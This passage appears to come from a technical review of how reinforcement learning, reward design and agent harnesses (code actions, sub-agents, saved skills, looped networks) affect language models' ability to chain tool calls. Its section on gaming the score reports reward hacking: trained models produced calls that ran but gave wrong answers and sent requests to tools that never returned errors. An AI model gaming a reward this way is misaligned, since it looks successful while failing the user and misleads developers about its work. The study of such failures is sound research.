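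RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. When training included pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to about 15% on chains of four, although the model had not trained on chains of either length.

Further rejection fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs did not have this effect. It reached 15% on new pairs and at most 2.6% on chains of three, whereas RL on pairs reached 64% and 27%. He et al. also found that RL carried over to longer problems better than imitation did.

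Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify responses to the three-function problems. The starting model and the models trained by RL on single functions or by fine-tuning on pairs ignored the composition altogether in more than half of their responses. The model trained by RL on pairs never did this, and most of its mistakes came from misapplying a single function. It still fell short of the independence baseline. Its 64% score on pairs implies about 80% per function, which predicts 51% on chains of three, but it scored 27%.

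They also let the models make up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. They reasoned that if RL only made known answers more likely, the starting model should catch up with the RL-trained model given many attempts. On chains of five functions, the gap between them instead grew with more attempts, from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because reweighting can also widen the gap. Suppose RL raises the chance of a right answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The gap is about one point with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model succeeds about 1% of the time and the trained one almost always. The other gains would also fit Ni and colleagues' formula. Going from 5% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 8, and going from 1% to 15% multiplies them by about 17, both well under 100. The two papers disagree more about whether to call the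 result a new skill than about what RL does to the scores.

The ability also carried over to another task. The researchers taught one model the basic skills of the number puzzle Countdown, then trained it by RL on string functions, including combinations of them, but not on Countdown. It solved 35% of three-number puzzles, compared with 17% without the RL and 20% after RL on single string functions. A model that had practised combining string functions but had never learned Countdown's basic skills failed completely. This suggests that practice at chaining one set of tools could help with another set if the model can already use each tool in it.

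### When two-part examples had to come first

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (*Select and Improve*, 2026) found no such gain and say their results are in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solved problems in an unfamiliar arithmetic with 11 renamed numbers. Some problems gave a starting value and a series of steps and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting value. In the combined problems, the answer to one part became an input to the next.

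One model was fine-tuned on data that included combined problems with two parts, and another only on separate problems. Both then went through RL on combined problems with three to five parts. The first model improved substantially. The second did not improve at all, although it had learned the separate skills.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that RL mostly chooses between methods the model has already seen. A solution could work forwards through the steps or backwards from the result, and each method suited one type of problem. A model fine-tuned on both methods picked between them at random and solved 47% of problems with six to nine steps. After RL on problems of that length, it used the right method for each type and solved 95.7%. Models fine-tuned on only one method reached 58.3% and 50.8% after RL, because it never taught them the other method.

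The RL problems also had to be harder than the fine-tuning ones. When the model trained with both methods did RL on problems of two to five steps, the same lengths used in fine-tuning, it solved only 60% of longer problems. This agrees with Kong and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning and RL should use different combinations.

### Chaining ordinary maths problems

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics, using Qwen3 base models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. They made harder problems by chaining existing ones. In one example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of *n* for which |2*n* − 7| = 3, which is 7. The composed prompt calls this sum X, defines Y as X − 6, and replaces the number 1 in the second problem with Y. The final answer is therefore the second problem's original answer, so no new one has to be written.

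They chained problems because RL runs out of useful ones. When Qwen3-4B trained on about 12,000 standard problems, it soon solved about 75% of them in all eight attempts. It could learn nothing more from those, just as it could have learned nothing from problems it always failed. Chaining easy problems in pairs made many of them hard enough to be useful again.

After practice on chains of two, the models did much better on chains of three than models trained on the original problems:

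| Qwen3 model | RL on single problems | RL on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the wording of the composed problems. The 4B model's results on ordinary benchmarks are better evidence that using the earlier answer mattered. Each training run used about 12,000 problems. The model's average over six benchmarks was 28.1% after RL on single problems and 30.3% after RL on chains of two. Training with the same two problems in one prompt but no link between them gave 24.8%. When the prompt supplied the first answer, the result was 28.0%, no better than with single problems. These differences are small, but they suggest that the model has to work out the intermediate value itself to benefit from chained problems. For an agent, a training task that already states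 the flight's destination would teach little about taking it from the flight record.

Starting with chains of three worked no better than starting with chains of two, but training in stages worked better. A model that moved from single problems to chains of two and then chains of three reached 34.4% and then 36.4%. It probably also trained for longer, which would explain part of the gain.

### What explains the disagreement

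The studies differ in what the starting model had practised and in the difficulty of the RL tasks:

| Study | Starting model | Combined tasks before RL | RL tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | 45 million parameters, trained from scratch | none | mixed pairs | stayed at 0% |
| Ni and colleagues | the same | 2.5% of pretraining | mixed pairs | 75% before RL, then up to 10 points more |
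| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | none in fine-tuning | three to five parts | no gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | the same | two-part examples in fine-tuning | three to five parts | large gain |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | none in fine-tuning | pairs | chains of three rose from 5% to about 30% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | no fine-tuning | pairs of problems | 69% on chains of three, against 40% |

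The difference in starting models explains the contrast between Ni and colleagues' results and Yuan and colleagues' results fairly well. Llama 3.1 had almost certainly been trained on a great deal of code in which one function's output feeds another, while the small models had never been trained on their two operations together. This difference does not fully explain why Krishnamurthy and colleagues' second model, Qwen2.5, failed. Qwen2.5 is much smaller than Llama, but it had also been pretrained on ordinary text and code.

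The depth of the RL tasks is the more likely cause there. Yuan and colleagues started RL on problems with two functions, which their model already solved some of the time, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three to five parts. A model that solves 10% of pairs, and is equally reliable on each part of a longer problem, would solve 1% of problems with four parts and 0.3% of those with five, so most groups of eight attempts would contain no success. *Compositional Self-Improvement* supports this explanation. On string problems with four functions in that paper, RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy even with twice the training budget. Supervised training on compositions reached 40–48% on the same problems, and RL then raised this to 50–61%.

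A direct test would be to take the model that Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned only on separate problems and train it with RL on two-part problems. If the model improved, depth would explain the conflict. If it didn't, the cause would have to be the model or its fine-tuning, perhaps because the worked solutions always ended after one problem and taught it to stop there.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, come closest to reconciling the two sides. They pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew everything it had seen, and then trained it with a pass-or-fail reward. During RL, the model first became more reliable at single replacements, then learned to combine several into one valid step, which it reused elsewhere. It solved new problems that the starting model rarely solved with far more attempts.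 Whether these combined steps appeared depended on whether pretraining had organised the basic skills into a procedure. The main result also held for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, where the trained model found compact solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024.

Training on skills separately is sometimes enough for a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on two maths skills separately almost never carried over to problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used RL to train Qwen3-4B on six separate skills for programming simulations of bouncing objects, such as rotating the box or adding gravity. Success on unseen combinations rose from near zero to 60–70%. The paper attributes the difference to the task, since two pieces of simulation code can be merged directly, whereas a maths problem may need a new line of reasoning. Tool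 chains resemble the code in this respect when the schemas make clear which output fits which input.

The shape of a chain also affects how soon reward can teach it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, the Countdown study described in the section on training data, models learned solutions that split into balanced halves before they learned deep ones, in which each operation needs the result of the one before. They remained unreliable on some deep shapes. A long line of tool calls, each depending on the last, is also deep, so a developer should track accuracy by depth and shape during training, as well as average reward.

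### Three ways to score a chain

A pass-or-fail reward needs only a checkable answer, but it scores an attempt that nearly succeeded the same as one that failed completely. ToolRL (Qian et al., 2025) instead compares the model's calls with a reference solution and gives credit for each match. This requires someone to write the reference solutions, and, as with the restaurant filters, it gives a lower reward to valid solutions that make the calls in a different order.

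Kulkarni and colleagues designed TIER to give partial credit without a reference solution. It checks the calls against the tools' schemas, runs them, and compares the final answer with the expected one:

*R* = *R*(format) + *R*(schema) + *R*(execution) + *R*(answer)

The four parts add up to at most 10, and training uses the total scaled to between 0 and 1.

- **Format** is worth 1 point if the reply has a readable structure. If it doesn't, the whole score is 0.
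- **Schema** is worth up to 3 points: 1 if every tool name is real, 1 for argument names and 1 for argument types. Each mismatch costs 0.25 of the relevant point, counted over the whole plan. An invented tool name loses all 3 points.
- **Execution** is worth 1 point, but only if every call runs, because a failed call makes the later calls that depend on it useless.
- **Answer** is worth 5 points.

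For the question "What is the temperature in Fahrenheit where my flight lands?", some possible attempts would score as follows:

| Attempt | Format | Schema | Execution | Answer | TIER | Pass-or-fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls a tool that does not exist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Misnames one argument, so a call fails | 1 | 2.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
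| Uses the hotel's city, and every call runs | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Looks up the flight and stops | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Correct chain | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Partial credit lets GRPO learn from a group of attempts that all fail. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four of eight attempts call a tool that does not exist and the other four run but give a wrong answer, a pass-or-fail reward scores all eight 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With TIER, the first four score 0.1 and the other four 0.5. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so training makes the attempts that ran more likely and the others less likely.

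TIER gives no credit for linking calls, however, so only the points for the answer favour a correct chain. An agent that looks up the flight and stops gets the same 0.5 as one that completes a chain with the wrong city. An agent that attempts the chain but misnames one argument gets less than either.

### How the three rewards compared

Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each reward, keeping the model, settings and number of attempts the same. The pass-or-fail reward produced the collapse on chains described earlier. These are the other results on DepthBench, including two versions of TIER with one check removed:

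| Reward | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL | 90.00% | 14.74% | 17.33% | 24.44% | 0% | 0% |
| TIER without schema checks | 87.29% | 12.63% | 6.67% | 2.22% | 0% | 0% |
| TIER without the execution check | 95.21% | 14.74% | 20.00% | 22.22% | 0% | 0% |
| Full TIER | 99.38% | 97.89% | 100% | 93.33% | 90% | 90% |

The results with the full reward show no sign of a failure to combine calls. If each call succeeds independently 99.38% of the time, the expected success rate (the independence baseline) is 98.8% for two calls and 96.3% for six. There are only about ten tasks at depth six, so a score of 90% there means one failure.

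It is less certain why ToolRL scored poorly. Kulkarni and colleagues say that its reward punishes valid alternatives, which become more common in longer tasks. But a chain of two dependent calls often has only one possible order, and ToolRL already fell to 14.74% at depth two. Its scores then rose slightly up to depth four, whereas this explanation implies that they should fall. On NESTFUL, where most tasks have long chains, the model trained with ToolRL's reward got 47.6% exactly right, compared with 68.4% for TIER. It could therefore write nested calls, and some of its failure on DepthBench may come from the reply format or from that particular training run.

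On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the ToolRL model scored 0.38%, compared with 33.38% for the untrained model. It also almost always called a tool when none was relevant. The model seems to have stopped responding to the situation, perhaps because its reward had taught it to reproduce reference calls. Supervised fine-tuning scored 19.25% on the multi-turn tasks, also below the untrained model. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this to copying a single solution for each task.

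Accuracy changed surprisingly abruptly when parts of the reward were removed or restored. With only the schema checks it was 22% at depth four, and adding the execution check raised it to 93%. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the model needs every part of the reward at once, but the paper reports a single score for each reward, with no repeated runs to show how much results vary by chance. One training curve suggests that timing matters too. With ordinary GRPO and the full reward, progress stalled from about step 100 to step 350, then jumped after step 400. A run with a weaker reward could have ended before a similar jump. The success of the full reward is better established, because overall accuracy exceeded 90% with three RL algorithms, although DAPO got only 76% at depth three and 70% at depth six.

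### When the model games the score

Partial credit can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wants. Kulkarni and colleagues saw two forms of this.

When the answer was worth fewer points, the model learned to write well-formed calls that ran but gave wrong answers, and training stalled before the reward for right answers could have an effect. This happened because lowering the points for the answer raises the share of the maximum reward that a wrong answer can earn. If the answer were worth 1 point instead of 5, a plan that ran but gave the wrong answer would get 5 of 6 points, or 83% of the maximum, compared with 50% when the answer is worth 5 points.

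The other case occurred when they removed the schema checks and kept the execution check. The model began to send most requests, whatever the user had asked, to a few tools that always ran without errors. Accuracy on single calls was 87.29%, down from 94.38% with the pass-or-fail reward, so adding a check had made the model worse. An agent in the travel example might learn to call the calendar tool for every question, because that tool accepts any time and never returns an error.

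Pass-or-fail rewards can reinforce mistakes when the model can guess the answer. This was rare in the maths experiments, where Xu and colleagues found that only 0.43% of attempts reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate value, so rewarding the final answer also rewarded getting the intermediate value right. But an agent asked "Will it rain where my flight lands?" can check the wrong city and still be right about half the time, if rain is as likely as not, and training will then reward the mistake. Asking for the temperature instead avoids most of this problem.

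### How training got off 0%

The untrained Qwen3-8B solved none of the DepthBench chains, but after training with TIER it solved nearly all of them. This is compatible with Ni and colleagues' theorem, under which a model with no chance of a right answer stays at zero, because a model can score 0% on a test and still have a small chance of solving each task. With about 95 test tasks at depth two, a model with a 1% chance on each would fail them all more than a third of the time, and one with a 3% chance would do so about one time in 18. With eight attempts per prompt, a 3% chance would give at least one right answer on about a fifth of the prompts, which is plenty for RL to learn from.

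The system prompt that Kulkarni and colleagues print also includes a template for a two-call chain and rules for using placeholders such as `API_RESPONSE_0`, so the model did not have to discover the idea of linking calls. The template was evidently not enough for the untrained model, but its success when given three worked examples suggests that it was already close to being able to chain calls.

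Many of the training tasks were chains too. Kulkarni and colleagues say that about half of the 1,710 requests need several calls. The test set seems to contain about 235 of these, so roughly 600 of the 944 training tasks would need several calls.

The model trained with the pass-or-fail reward had the same prompts and starting point, so these conditions don't explain the whole result. The most likely explanation is that partial credit made valid calls much more common, first on single calls and then inside chains. Once most attempted chains ran, some gave the right answer, and the 5 points for the answer became the main influence on training. With the pass-or-fail reward, the model may have found right answers almost only on single-call tasks and learned to answer with one call. Kulkarni and colleagues report nothing that would confirm this, such as how often the untrained model solved a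 chain in 1,000 attempts or what happened without the template in the prompt.

TIER's result is therefore good evidence that a better reward can make a rare success reliable, but it does not show that reward can create a new ability.

### Setting up the training

Before RL, a developer can give the model perhaps 100 attempts at a sample of chains of each depth. At depths where it succeeds on at least a few per cent of attempts, a pass-or-fail reward may be enough. Where it almost never succeeds, the developer can start with shorter chains, fine-tune on some two-call examples first, put worked examples in the prompt, or give partial credit. The experiments above support each of these options, and they can be combined. As the model improves, the developer should replace tasks it always solves with deeper chains made from the same tools.

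Giving partial credit requires tools that the model can run many times. Kulkarni and colleagues tried to train on two larger public collections of tool calls, with about 10,000 and 60,000 examples. Neither came with working tools, so they used substitutes that only returned the arguments they received. Models trained on these collections scored 24.12% and 21.22% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, compared with 39.12% after training on 1,240 examples from DepthBench. In the larger collection, reference calls often did not match the tools' own schemas, so the reward penalised correct calls.

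If a training task asks the agent to look up a flight and email the arrival time to a relative, eight attempts with real tools could send eight emails every time the task comes up. The developer therefore needs a simulated email tool, and probably simulated versions of any service that charges per call. The DepthBench tools always return the same result for the same input and are never slow or unavailable, so its scores do not measure how well this training prepares an agent for less reliable services. The execution check also misses plausible false values, because the call still runs. To train an agent to notice such errors, the developer has to plant them in the simulated tools and give the full reward only when the final answer is correct despite them.

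## Changing how the chain is carried out: code, sub-agents and looped networks

Instead of training the model further, a developer can change the harness so that the model meets fewer unfamiliar situations. The coverage factor of He and colleagues grows when a situation is common in chains but rare in training. More training data on that situation lowers the factor, and so can a harness that makes the situation less common in chains. In the ordinary agent loop, the model carries every value from one call to the next by reading it in a result and writing it out again, but code can pass the values instead.

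### The destination as a variable

Take the question "What is the temperature in Fahrenheit where my flight lands?" In a harness that accepts code, the model can answer it with three lines of Python:

```
flight = flight_lookup("XY204")
celsius = weather_check(city=flight["city"])
print(unit_converter(celsius))
```

The model never writes the city name or the temperature, so it can't miscopy either, but it still has to choose the right record. If it wrote `hotel["city"]` after looking up a hotel, the script would run without an error and report the temperature for the wrong city. Code also doesn't fix format mismatches, such as passing an airport code to a weather tool that takes city names.

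Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, made an early case for this method, which they called CodeAct. The model writes Python at every turn, and the harness runs it and returns the output or error message. Variables carry over from one turn to the next. They compared code with JSON (the structured text format of most tool calls) and with plain text commands on 82 tasks that typically needed several calls to several tools. Code had the highest or joint-highest success rate with 12 of 17 models. A GPT-4 version from late 2023 solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 52.4% with JSON and 53.7% with text, and took about two fewer turns with code.

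The exceptions included Claude Instant, which solved 31.7% with JSON and only 20.7% with code. No open model got above 16% in any format. All these models are obsolete, and developers have since trained newer ones heavily on JSON calls, so the size of the gap in 2024 is weak evidence about current agents.

The evidence closest to chains of business tools comes from *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), which compared code with JSON calling on sequential tasks. It found no difference on short chains, but code was ahead by 18.8 percentage points on chains of 12 or more calls. The paper attributes the gap to the extra turn that JSON calling needs for every link. If code solved every task, an error rate of about 2% per link would put JSON that far behind over 12 links. The gain therefore looks like a reduction in accumulated error, which is useful but doesn't show that code helps a model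 with combinations it has never seen.

Code also helps when one result leads to many calls, because a loop over 70 cities takes no more code than a loop over seven. In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped making JSON calls altogether when a task needed more than about 70 of them at once.

On office tasks, *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) found that calling tools from code used far fewer tokens than calling them directly, with similar or slightly better results. On one of its benchmarks, scripts averaged only about two tool calls each, so the agents chained few calls together. Agents that had only a shell (a command line where they could run any program) did better and cost less.

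### Keeping long text away from the model

A tool may return more text than a model can use well. Suppose the traveller asks which hotels near the airport let guests check in after midnight, and the answer is somewhere in the reviews of 30 hotels. In the agent loop, all the reviews enter the context and stay there. A harness can instead save them in a file or a Python variable and let the model read short extracts. Researchers call this context offloading.

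Code can search the stored text for the word "midnight", but it can't determine whether "we got in very late and nobody minded" answers the question. The harness needs a sub-agent for that, which is a separate run of a model with a fresh context. The sub-agent receives one hotel's reviews and one question, and returns a short reply to the agent that called it. If the sub-agent is available as a function in code, a script can call it once for each hotel and collect the answers in a list.

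The Recursive Language Model (RLM) combines offloaded text, code and sub-agents called from code. A root model directs the work in a Python session and sees at most 20,000 characters of output from each block of code. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) hypothesise that a good harness helps with unfamiliar tasks by splitting them so that every model call gets a familiar, solvable kind of input. They call a task split this way "locally in-distribution", though they test whether the model handles the sub-tasks reliably and don't check whether similar inputs appeared in its training.

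### Training on short tasks, testing on long ones

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, in four set-ups:

- The whole text goes into the prompt and the model answers directly.
- Pi, an open-source harness for coding agents, keeps the text in a file. The model searches it with shell commands and can request sub-agents through ordinary tool calls.
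- A version of CodeAct keeps the text in a Python variable, with no sub-agents.
- The RLM does the same and adds sub-agents that code can call.

They used GRPO on short versions of six tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. For the RLM they trained only on the root model's output, so the sub-agents had to rely largely on abilities the model already had. These are the scores on the long versions, before and after training on a mixture of all six short tasks:

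| Task | Length, test against training | Whole text in prompt | Pi | Code only | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2: find one of several similar passages | 64 times | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.33 | 0.00 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| GraphWalks: follow links through a graph | 2–8 times | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| LongBench-Pro: mixed questions on long documents | 8 times | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
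| OOLONG: classify questions and compare totals | 8 times | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs: pair users by the types of their questions | 4 times | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
| Ada-LEval: pick the best of many answers | 16 times | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.10 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.46 |

The RLM did best on every task. Putting the whole text in the prompt often gave the highest reward on the short training tasks, but little of that performance carried over to the long ones. On MRCRv2 and most of GraphWalks, the long texts exceeded the model's normal limit of 262,144 tokens. Zhang and colleagues extended the limit artificially, but this method was still very unlikely to do well there. The other four tasks are a fairer comparison, and the RLM's lead on them is smaller, though still large on OOLONG-Pairs.

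The limits on Pi may also have lowered its scores. On four of the six tasks, a Pi run could start at most 100 sub-agents and scored zero if it reached a limit. The RLM used 321 sub-agent calls in one successful OOLONG test. Zhang and colleagues added the limits because earlier Pi runs had overfilled the context and timed out, and they gave Pi extra instructions on the tasks where it struggled most. However, they were testing their own method, which Zhang and Khattab had introduced in earlier work with Tim Kraska.

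### Where code was enough

**GraphWalks needs no judgement.** The file is a list of links such as "A -> B", and a question might ask for every node that points to a given one. A line or two of code can find them in a list of any length. In one pair of runs, the RLM solved a short and a long version with almost the same three turns and no sub-agents. Pi, trained on GraphWalks alone, learned a sequence of search commands that also worked on a file 16 times longer. MRCRv2 was similar, and the score for code without sub-agents rose from 0.00 to 0.56.

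OOLONG is different because the file contains general-knowledge questions without their categories, so a model has to read each one to find out, for example, whether questions about people outnumber questions about places. The trained RLM split a file of 787 questions into batches of 20, sent the batches to sub-agents for classification and counted the answers in code. It used the same program on a file of 6,374 questions, making 321 sub-agent calls instead of 41. The sub-agents classified about 84% of the questions correctly on the long version, hardly more than before training, so most of the gain came from the root model learning how to divide the work.

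The 84% would be far too low for a chain of tool calls. A few wrong labels among thousands rarely change which category is larger, but one wrong city makes the whole travel answer wrong. OOLONG therefore shows that a harness can repeat a learned step many times, but it is weaker evidence that a harness can pass a single value correctly through several calls.

Pi failed on OOLONG after a pass-or-fail reward had reinforced a lucky guess during training. It had asked a sub-agent to count the questions of two types with a shell command, although the file did not record the types. The sub-agent returned 12 and 1, and the answer based on those numbers happened to be right. On a file eight times longer, Pi made the same requests, received the same 12 and 1, and gave the same answer, which was now wrong.

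The theory in the paper has a term for this kind of failure. If *R* is the highest possible reward, then the average reward on new tasks is at least

*R* − ε(training) − *R* × ε(plan) − ε(execution)

The training term is the shortfall on the training tasks. The plan term measures, from 0 to 1, how much the programs the model writes for new tasks differ from those it writes for training tasks. The execution term is the reward lost when a familiar program runs on a new task. If *R* is 1 and each term is 0.05, the system scores at least 0.85. In the OOLONG failure, Pi's plan barely changed and the whole reward was lost in execution. The bound guarantees nothing unless a tester measures the plan and execution terms, and the execution term is easy to miss when a sub-agent returns a plausible number.

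### From tweets to chat transcripts

Zhang and colleagues also changed the subject matter between training and test. In one experiment, the model learned to rank 300 tweets by how well they matched a description, such as tweets that quietly accuse a government of playing both sides. At test, it had to rank 300 conversations between people and chatbots by how well they matched a described fault in the chatbot's behaviour. The RLM wrote much the same program for both tasks. It extracted the identifiers, asked one sub-agent per document for a relevance score, and sorted the results. In two other experiments, the model went from ranking pieces of writing to ranking maths problems, and from one kind of question classification to another. The RLM transferred best in all three experiments.

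Absolute scores remained modest. After training on the mixture of six short tasks, the RLM improved from 0.12 to 0.30 on the maths ranking and from 0.07 to 0.19 on the chatbot transcripts. Transfer also depended on the training task. An RLM trained only on OOLONG-Pairs scored 0.72 on long versions of that task but 0 on MRCRv2. The model had learned particular ways to divide work, and general skill with the harness was not enough for transfer.

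For an agent with business tools, the equivalent would be a model that learned to look up a flight record and check something about it, then did the same with invoices. The experiments don't test this. Most of the tasks are to find, classify or rank things in long documents, and the sub-agents receive text from the root model and don't have to satisfy an outside service's schema.

### RLM-27B and the 26.9% gain

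On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks helped less. The average for Qwen3.8-27B, a stronger open model, rose from 46.1 to 48.5 in the RLM harness. Zhang and colleagues then tried what they call surrogate harness training. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a separate portion of each benchmark and some recorded runs, and asked it to find a program that solves the task and to build an artificial task that the same program solves. For three of the benchmarks, the artificial tasks used fake sub-agents that returned prepared answers, with some mistakes added to imitate the errors real models make when they read a lot of text.

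They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 8,015 runs by the root model on these artificial tasks and 1,465 runs by sub-agents. The resulting model, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5 in the same harness, up 12.4 points (26.9%). It took 6.5 turns per task, down from 18.4, and used sub-agents in 97% of runs, up from 43%.

The gain was far from even. The last column below gives the number of test questions that share a run of 13 words with the training questions:

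| Benchmark | Before | RLM-27B | Questions with shared wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| LooGLE-v2 | 51.4 | 82.0 | 197 of 206 |
| CTC-Bench | 19.1 | 39.8 | 535 of 535 |
| ExpertLongBench | 53.1 | 71.2 | 350 of 350 |
| CorpusQA | 48.4 | 61.6 | 81 of 81 |
| OOLONG-Real | 33.3 | 43.2 | 232 of 577 |
| LongReason | 85.3 | 90.1 | 0 of 794 |
| OBLIQ-Bench | 13.5 | 15.2 | 0 of 151 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 64.8 | 64.9 | 0 of 830 |

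The five benchmarks with shared wording gained 18.5 points on average, and the three without gained 2.2. The shared text is mostly instructions and question templates, while the documents and answers are different, so this is not simple leakage. LongReason also had little room to improve. Still, the training tasks were built with knowledge of the test, so the 26.9% shows what targeted practice can do for a known kind of task but is much weaker evidence about tasks nobody anticipated.

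In a last experiment, which comes closer to a chain, Zhang and colleagues combined 87 tasks that RLM-27B had learned to solve, with a success rate of 97.5%, into sequences of four. The model got each new task only after answering the previous one correctly, and had two attempts at each. If success on each task were independent, it would finish 90% of the sequences. Working through all four tasks in one continuous history, it finished only 55.2%. Telling it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered the completion rate to 47.2%, while fine-tuning it on artificial examples of such handovers raised the rate to 77.5%.

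The same fine-tuning lowered the original Qwen3.8-27B's score from 19.3% to 9.9%, so handing over work helped only a model that could already do the separate tasks. The four tasks were also unrelated, with no answer used as input to the next, so the experiment measures how well a model copes with a growing history. A fresh context should help with that, but it can't help an agent choose the right city from the flight record.

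### Saving a combination that worked

Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCraft*, tested agents that can save a working sequence of calls as a small program, called a skill, and run it later with new inputs instead of working out the chain again. The agent first checks its library for a suitable skill. If it finds none, it solves the task with ordinary calls, writes the sequence as code with blanks for the inputs, and runs it. The harness rejects code that doesn't parse and skills whose output consists mostly of empty or "unknown" fields.

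Their benchmark has 126 tasks in 21 families, such as collecting several facts about each of several dog breeds, so the same chain recurs within a task. With skills, GPT-5.2 used 79% fewer tokens on tasks it solved both with and without them, and its success rate rose from 87% to 90%. Success rates generally rose more for weaker models, with GLM-4.7 going from 72% to 86%, although Kimi-K2-Thinking stayed at 44%.

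Chen and colleagues then let skills call other skills, and GPT-5.2 fell from 90% to 79%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 96% but used more tokens than with flat skills. In one failure, a basic skill returned an empty field for a rare dog breed. A second skill crashed when it tried to split that field into words, and this also crashed the skill compiling the encyclopaedia. Saved chains accumulate errors as ordinary ones do, and an early bug spreads to everything built on it.

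Skills transferred well between difficulty levels. Gemini 3 Pro solved 16 of the 21 hard tasks without skills and 19 with skills it had saved from easy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 20 to 21. But the easy and hard tasks came from the same families and differed mainly in how many items they had and how many calls each item needed. The results therefore show that an agent can reuse a familiar chain on a larger job, but leave open whether it can join its skills in an order it has never tried.

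In a small test with eight hard tasks, skills also transferred between models. Skills written by Claude worked every time for all four models tested and used 54–81% fewer tokens. The effect of skills written by MiniMax-M2.1 ranged from an 18% saving to a 48% increase in cost. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, similarly reports a case study in which curated skills worked better than those that agents generated for themselves.

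Saving skills isn't always worthwhile. Chen and colleagues compared three methods on 48 of the tasks: ordinary calls, saved skills, and throwaway scripts with the values written directly into the code. Claude solved 47 with ordinary calls, 43 with saved skills and 46 with throwaway scripts, while GPT-5.2 solved 45, 43 and 41. Both models solved the most tasks with ordinary calls, but these used about 11 to 20 times as many tokens as the throwaway scripts. The differences in success amount to only a few tasks and could be chance.

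### Running the same layers several times

A looped language model changes the network itself. For each token it writes, it sends its internal state through a shared block of layers several times, where an ordinary model makes a single pass:

*h*(*t*) = *F*(*h*(*t* − 1))

Here *h*(*t*) is the state after *t* passes through the block *F*, which uses the same weights each time. Repeating the block adds computation per token without adding parameters.

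Looping may help models combine what they have learned, because it gives the later step access to the same layers as the earlier one. In the experiments on two-step questions, a fact that a model had learned only in isolation was often unavailable in the upper layers, where the second step takes place. Popescu and colleagues tested whether loops improve tool calls, though they did not test this explanation directly. They fine-tuned two looped models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, which make up to four passes per token, on a public set of function-calling examples.

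On NESTFUL, where the model has to write a whole nested plan, Ouro-2.6B reached a win rate (the share of tasks with a correct final answer) of 0.371, compared with 0.345 for Qwen3-8B, which has three times as many parameters. However, Qwen3-8B did better on every other NESTFUL measure, including the choice of functions, the arguments and the share of plans that matched the reference completely (0.246 against 0.204). Ouro's four passes through 2.6 billion parameters also take roughly as much computing as one pass through a model of 10 billion, so the looped model mainly saves memory.

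The comparisons with models of similar size are harder to interpret. On NESTFUL, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.000 for final answers both before and after the same fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B went from 0.000 to 0.063. The most likely explanation for Qwen3-1.7B's zeros is that the grader could not read its output at all. It also scored 0.000 for choosing the right functions, while the version its developer had trained to follow instructions scored 0.924. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B got 67% of BFCL's simple single-call tasks right but only 3% of those that needed several independent calls, which suggests it had trouble writing several calls in the expected format. Ouro's large lead over these models is therefore weak evidence that it is better at composition.

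The instruction-trained Qwen models are a better comparison because they can write the format. They scored 0.134 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.292 at 4 billion, both below Ouro-2.6B, but they had not been trained on the fine-tuning data.

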